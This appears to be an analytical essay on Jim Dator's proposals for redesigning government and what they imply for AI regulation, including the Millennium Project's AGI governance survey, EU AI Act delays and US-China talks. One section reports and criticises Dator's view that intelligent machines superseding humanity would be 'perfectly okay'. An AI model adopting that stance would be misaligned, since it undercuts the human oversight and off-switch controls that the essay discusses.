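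He gives three reasons why the comparison breaks down. Complementarity is a precise mathematical statement, whereas politics involves values and power. Political opinion has many more than two dimensions. Politicians, unlike particles, deliberately influence the elections that are supposed to measure opinion. He therefore treats the idea as a useful reminder rather than a rigorous theory.

He then recommends, among other institutions, legislatures with two chambers and independent courts. Dator accuses the framers of the United States Constitution of Newtonian thinking, but they had already created both. Aerts (2005), in *Towards a New Democracy*, uses quantum theory to propose a "quantum parliament", which is meant to prevent a majority from abusing a search for consensus when it knows it can win the vote that follows. Dator gets random selection and mediation from the same physics. Three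 writers start from quantum theory and reach very different institutions, so something other than the physics is guiding their choices.

Dunagan largely concedes the point. He told Fisher that the book manuscript that first interested him in quantum politics explained the failures of mechanical thinking well. But he said that turning quantum physics into a political system was "extremely difficult" and produced very few new ideas, with sortition among the more interesting. He replied that people should keep trying, in many different ways.

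Dator answers that existing constitutions also rest on a picture of nature, and an old one. IFTF's *On Governance* lists the assumptions behind governments that people built "as we would build clocks": that reality is predictable and mechanical, that powers can balance each other, that deliberation produces fair laws, and that self-interest can serve the common good. Only the first has much to do with physics, and people can test the others by looking at how governments perform.

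Dator could drop the physics without weakening his case much. The Athenians chose officials by lot more than two thousand years before quantum physics, and there is better evidence from psychology that people act from habit and fear.

### Whether anyone can design a government for a complex society

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that about half of the national constitutions written since 1789 lasted less than twenty years. Short lives need not trouble Dator, who wants constitutions to change as societies do. More worryingly, many of these constitutions ended with a coup or a new ruler, not because citizens had thought of something better.

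*Against Design* describes the difficulty of foreseeing how people will use the rules, which would be greatest for a world government. Dator's outline partly addresses this by having citizens continually interpret and "fine-tune" what they had decided. That would help them correct mistakes, but it would also make rules less dependable, and people who attended every meeting could keep changing them.

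In a 2026 response to Dator, Lonny Avi Brooks offers a more practical way to deal with uncertainty. Brooks works in Afrofuturism, which imagines free Black futures in the light of slavery and its aftermath. His version of quantum governance has four principles: plurality, accountability to ancestors, design around relationships, and healing. He wants councils to answer to earlier and later generations, and to treat the knowledge of elders, songs and stories as "ancestral intelligence" that ranks at least as high as digital AI. He has already run a game called *AfroRithms from the Future*, in which players invent objects and systems from Black and Indigenous perspectives, with more than forty organisations.

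Brooks's "Quantum Council" would try several policies at once. In his example, a city facing the climate crisis runs three season-long programmes: one based on Indigenous ecology, one on urban farming from the African diaspora and one on new technology. The city learns from all three before choosing the one that helps most, and it can reverse a policy that fails.

This answers much of the objection in *Against Design*, since nobody has to know in advance what will work. But one season is too short to judge most climate policies, and a city can't easily undo a sea wall. Residents would also have to agree on what counts as helping most.

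The quantum comparison works poorly here as well. Brooks likens the three programmes to superposition, in which a quantum system combines several possible states until a measurement produces one result. His proposal is closer to an ordinary policy trial. It is useful because the city can compare the results of all three programmes, whereas a physicist can't go back and inspect the results that the measurement didn't produce.

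### How a new government could replace the old one

Dator lists getting the Constitution adopted as one of the framers' nine design problems, but none of his own four steps covers adoption. He relies mainly on existing government collapsing. In July 2025 he sent futures groups a message ironically thanking Donald Trump and Elon Musk for weakening the national government and making the Constitution seem less sacred. He wrote that people could now design something better "to fill the vacuum". In the 2026 essay, he describes a wider collapse, brought on by war, debt, climate change and public distrust, as both imminent and "provocatively appealing".

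Dator had described a similar opening in "Trumped," an essay the Journal of Futures Studies published in March 2017. He argued that if Trump did what he had promised, and Congress and the courts supported it, the destruction might give designers an opportunity "unequaled since 1789". Trump's first term ended with the Constitution still in force, but this doesn't refute Dator's forecast, which was conditional. Dator also acknowledged a problem by including the words "Lack of Plausible Visions" in the essay's full title, since designers can make little use of a crisis if they have no design ready.

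Even a ready design may fail. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, a council of 25 citizens drafted a new constitution and took suggestions from the public online. In 2012, two thirds of voters in an advisory referendum supported using the draft as the basis of a new constitution, but parliament did not adopt it. The old institutions had survived the crisis and still controlled the procedure. If they had collapsed, armed groups or a popular strongman might have taken power sooner than a citizens' council. Brooks also welcomes the openings that collapse can create, but he remembers the Middle Passage and calls collapse devastation as well as "compost".

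Dunagan agrees with Dator that crises give people more freedom to try new things. His experience in Hawaii also shows that public enthusiasm may lead to little. Around 1970 the Hawaii 2000 project held meetings across the state, and the main newspaper covered it daily. Yet by 2000, Dunagan told Fisher, people were living in some of the futures they had least wanted, with overcrowding and heavy reliance on imports and tourism. Dunagan, Dator and others then staged four possible futures for 600 people in the Hawaii 2050 project. They planned smaller versions for the other islands, but officials went back to ordinary meetings with whiteboards.

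Governments can adopt parts of Dator's proposal, such as random selection, through existing procedures. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens with a judge as chair. The assembly recommended removing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Randomly chosen citizens therefore helped change the constitution, although elected politicians wrote the question and voters made the final decision.

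Dunagan and Brooks have also worked on amending the US Constitution instead of replacing it. Democracy 2076's *Convening Facilitation Guide* lists both as participants in a December 2023 meeting. According to Democracy 2076's *June Report*, the participants agreed on three kinds of amendment: guaranteed rights or a universal basic income, new election rules, and changes to the structure of Congress. Each amendment would still need to be ratified by 38 states.

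## What does the argument imply for governing artificial intelligence?

Ratifying a constitutional amendment can take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Dator's argument seems to apply well to this mismatch, but he has written little about how to regulate AI. *Riding the Waves That Exist Now* explains how technology escapes government control, but Dator writes near the end that his thoughts on AI "will have to wait for another time". Most lessons for AI policy are therefore inferences from his general views.

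Dator wrote the essay for the Association of Professional Futurists as the 2024 Paris Olympics were ending. He argues that the real revolutionaries are the people who research, develop, make, sell and use disruptive technologies, not those who try to overthrow societies by violence, and he thinks all technologies are disruptive. By including users, he spreads responsibility very widely. A regulator would want to distinguish between these groups, because a developer decides what to release and with what safeguards, while most users can only choose whether to use the result.

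Technology changes faster than law and policy, a gap lawyers call the pacing problem. Faster lawmaking would close only part of it, because lawmakers would still face the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that it is hard to change. Emerging issues analysis, the method Dator taught to courts, tries to supply that knowledge sooner, but he complains that government has no systematic way to use even a good warning.

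### Why Congress closed its technology office

Dator's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise its committees on the likely effects of new technologies. He says it was "killed" just as it was becoming effective, because it might have delayed the sudden introduction of innovations and the companies that designed, made and sold them would not allow that.

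The history suggests that Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 for more ordinary reasons. Republicans had won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports often arrived too late for the relevant votes and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the office had survived by staying neutral between the parties, which made it useful to both but gave neither much reason to defend it.

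The missile defence dispute comes closest to Dator's version, since contractors had a lot of money at stake. But there is little evidence that manufacturers caused the closure. The office also could not delay a product, and Congress could ignore the reports it wrote.

Britain's Parliament opened a similar office in 1989 and Germany's in 1990, and both still operate. Dator could reply that they survive because they threaten nobody. The US Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the American office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has expanded its own technology assessments and published several on AI. American legislators can therefore get advice about AI, but no rule obliges them to act on it or explain why they have not. This part of Dator's complaint is valid regardless of who closed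 the American office.

### Four requirements for anticipatory democracy

Dator thinks the public did not protest at the closure because few people knew about futures studies or what it could do for them. Alvin Toffler had proposed a remedy in *Future Shock* (1970). He called it anticipatory democracy, meaning democracy in which citizens take part in thinking about and choosing long-term futures. Dator says it needs four things:

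- citizens who think about the future
- decision-makers who do so too
- organised futures research
- structures of government and of the economy that take the future into account

Dator writes that none of these existed when people first identified the needs, and that society is as far from meeting them now as it was 55 years ago. That is too gloomy, since Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. But neither gives the public much say over what a private company in another country invents.

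The fate of the technology office also suggests that interest in the future is not enough, because people who think hard about the future can still disagree about whether government should slow it down. Newt Gingrich, who was Speaker of the House when Congress closed the office, was a friend and admirer of Toffler and urged other members to read him. Few American decision-makers have been more futures-oriented. Dator notes that conservative futures organisations have had far more success than progressive ones in getting institutions to adopt their policies.

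Dator has not spelled out what his four requirements would mean for AI. One plausible version would give a public office the right to test powerful models before release and publish what it expected them to do. Legislators would have to respond to its warnings by a fixed date. AI laws would expire unless renewed, so that rules written for chatbots would not keep applying to autonomous agents by default. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this testing, but it has mostly relied on companies to grant access voluntarily.

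Dator refused some work for law firms because they let only senior partners into sessions on the firm's future. He thought clients, secretaries, janitors and parking attendants should participate as equals, and he writes that foresight "should not be secret knowledge". An AI company that keeps its forecasts of job losses or dangerous uses to itself would fail this standard, though Dator doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

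### Intelligent machines as humanity's children

Dator's views on AI differ from most arguments for regulation. He often calls intelligent machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. Sudia (2001), in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, used the word for machines that surpass humans in knowledge and reasoning, and proposed a legal framework for them, partly out of fear that they might become a super-race with contempt for human abilities. Dator contributed "Artilectual Salutations" to a symposium on Sudia's article. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies also lists his 2008 paper "On the Rights and Rites of Humans and Artilects". Interest in the subject in Hawaii began earlier. According to Harris, the court planners' 1988 article on robot rights was the earliest work on the subject found in a systematic search.

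In the preface to *Living Make-Belief*, Dator summarises his eighth chapter, which is about AI. Many people fear that the future will no longer need humans, but he answers that this would be "perfectly okay", because humans are "human becomings" who are always evolving, rather than fixed "human beings". He therefore thinks people should nourish "our cybernetic children and artilect companions" rather than resist them. His previous book, *Beyond identities*, also follows this idea of becoming, from Confucian ideas about the person to cyborgs, artilects and hiveminds.

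Tristan Markwell, who has blogged about *Living Make-Belief* chapter by chapter, summarizes the argument more fully. In his account, Dator begins with the mathematician Jack Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Dator then turns to a 2000 *Wired* article by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who called for safety measures against new technologies. Dator sees neither the appetite nor the capacity for such complex global governance. In the preface, Dator accepts succession but does not mention this doubt, so this report relies on Markwell's reading for it. Markwell adds his own examples, including decades of climate summits that achieved little.

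Markwell also reports three reasons why Dator distrusts present ideas about where AI will lead: the technology is at an early stage, it will change people's values and so soon make today's standards out of date, and storytellers made up the famous tales of hostile machines to win attention and money, not to forecast. Dator hopes for "full unemployment", in which machines do the work and people share the abundance, though he tells readers to doubt this hope. He also suggests that only beings far more intelligent than humans may be able to get humanity out of the trouble it has caused.

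If today's values can't be used to judge a future with artilects in charge, then Dator can't call that future perfectly okay any more than Joy can call it a disaster. Human evolution doesn't settle the matter either, because accepting that a species changes gradually over many generations is no reason to accept that a more powerful one might wipe it out. Joy worried largely about humans being wiped out, but Dator mainly replies to people who want humans to stay as they are forever, which is an easier position to attack.

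The comparison with children could also justify governing AI companies more closely, though Dator doesn't draw this conclusion. Parents usually try to teach a child not to hurt people, and other adults step in if they fail. Markwell ends by asking what humanity should pass on to such machines and suggests love, wonder and curiosity. At present a handful of companies decide this when they train their models. If these machines are humanity's children, the rest of humanity has a strong claim to a say in their upbringing.

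### Can people steer a wave they are told to surf?

Dator has compared social change to tsunamis since at least 1992, and by 1994 he was recommending surfing as the response. In the 2024 essay he says it is too late to stop the waves, although people "might have been successful" had they begun 60 years ago. He draws his lesson from the Olympic surfing at Teahupo'o in Tahiti, where the waves were dangerously large at the start of the competition and too small by the end, and contestants had to surf "the waves that exist, and not the waves they prefer". He applies the lesson to AI directly, but only in passing, when he asks how a community can thrive by eagerly embracing and adapting to sea-level rise, extreme heat and "astounding artificial intelligence".

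This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same essay. Dator says the main duty of futurists is to spot emerging issues while there is still time to "thwart or guide" them, and he regrets the loss of an office that he believes could have delayed innovations. He also says he has given up the idea that anyone can create preferred futures for everyone, yet his governance design is meant for the whole planet.

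Steering and surfing are partly compatible if they apply to different things. A country might be unable to undo the invention of large language models but still able to decide how courts use them, who shares the profits and what to do about later technologies. Dator makes roughly this connection in the book's preface, where he hopes that quantum governance will let people thrive in the turbulence. On that reading, new institutions help people live with AI but don't decide whether anyone should build it.

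The metaphor works less well for technologies that people are still making. Engineers train each new AI model in data centres that a government can find and inspect, whereas nobody makes an ocean wave. Dator's claim about revolutionaries depends on this difference, since he says that particular people cause technological change. If so, other people can license them, tax them, sue them or refuse to buy from them. Even at Teahupo'o, where the organisers could not change the waves, they could choose when to hold the competition within a ten-day window, and they called it off on days when conditions were unsuitable.

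### A plan that relies on existing states

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, starts from the opposite assumption. It has studied how governments could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems as well as humans can or better. According to its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project put 22 questions to 55 leading experts in the first phase of the study. In the second phase, 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible rules and five models of global governance. The third phase consists of five scenarios running to 2035.

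The Millennium Project's detailed report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), gives slightly different figures, counting 338 people who signed in during the last weeks of 2023 and 41 possible requirements. Only 229 of the 338 answered any questions. The rest looked at them without responding, so 335 is better understood as the number of people interested than as the number who gave opinions. The organisers used a real-time Delphi, a survey in which participants can read one another's comments and revise their answers until it closes. This helps participants learn from each other but also means their answers are not independent.

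The table shows how many participants rated each model's effectiveness as high or very high.

| Model of global governance | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and NGOs, working with narrow AI systems that each carry out particular rules | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised development of AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
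| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

Only ten points separate the best-rated model from the worst, and barely half the participants had much confidence in any of them. The decentralised model, which has no central authority, was rated above two models that depend on one. Participants agreed much more about particular safeguards. Seventy percent gave nine or ten out of ten to having both human and automatic ways to switch off an AGI that broke its operating rules, although one participant warned that an attacker could misuse the switch.

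The questions assumed much of what Dator doubts. Several were about what a UN agency should require when it certifies national licences, not whether states would agree to create the agency. The questions also covered only non-military systems, leaving out the uses that rival powers would be least willing to open to inspection. Some participants pointed out that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. The Millennium Project recommends learning from how three weapons treaties verify compliance, but one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal verification system. Talks to create one collapsed in 2001 after years of negotiation.

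International control has sometimes worked, however. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Markwell mentions the ozone layer as an exception to the record of failure. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were becoming available. Few companies make the most advanced AI chips either, which makes the plan for supervised computing centres conceivable. But a powerful AI model has no harmless substitute, because the abilities that make it valuable are often dangerous too.

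The study did lead to further work. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents, asked the project's Jerome Glenn to chair an expert panel on AGI. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The scientific panel and the dialogue can inform states but cannot license models or inspect companies.

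### Europe delays some rules and adds a ban

The European Union is a favourable test for the Millennium Project's approach, because its 27 member states already share a parliament, a court and binding laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first duties will therefore start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

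The evidence here supports Dator's emphasis on the power of developers and sellers better than the case of the technology office does. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. But the Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Enforcing the duties on time could have meant punishing companies for failing to meet unfinished standards.

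The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was more than seven years after one such app, DeepNude, caused an outcry in June 2019. But the amendment was in force within about eight months of the Commission proposing it in November 2025. European institutions can evidently act quickly when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product, but they are slower with a system that ranks job applicants, where the harm is harder to see and many businesses want to use it.

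The EU's founding treaties date from the 1950s and member states have rewritten them several times, so none of these delays comes from an eighteenth-century constitution. This is consistent with Dator's claim that no government anywhere suits a dream society, but it makes the age of the US Constitution a weaker explanation for slow AI rules. Technical standards take time to write under any constitution, and companies will lobby whoever writes them.

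### The United States and China start to talk

Any worldwide system of controls would need both the United States and China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control".

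US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If the agreement holds, it would cover the military uses that the Millennium Project's questions left out. Neither government has announced the licences, inspections or limits on computing power that the project's participants thought necessary.

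Dator's reported doubt about global governance therefore looks half right. The two governments are now somewhat willing to cooperate, but they have yet to show that they can write a rule and check that the other side obeys it. The talks also conflict with his deeper view, because "always under human control" implies a permanent human authority over machines that he sees no need to defend. An incident channel suits his surfing metaphor better, since it helps governments respond to accidents without limiting what anyone builds. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 limited no weapons, but five years later both countries signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.
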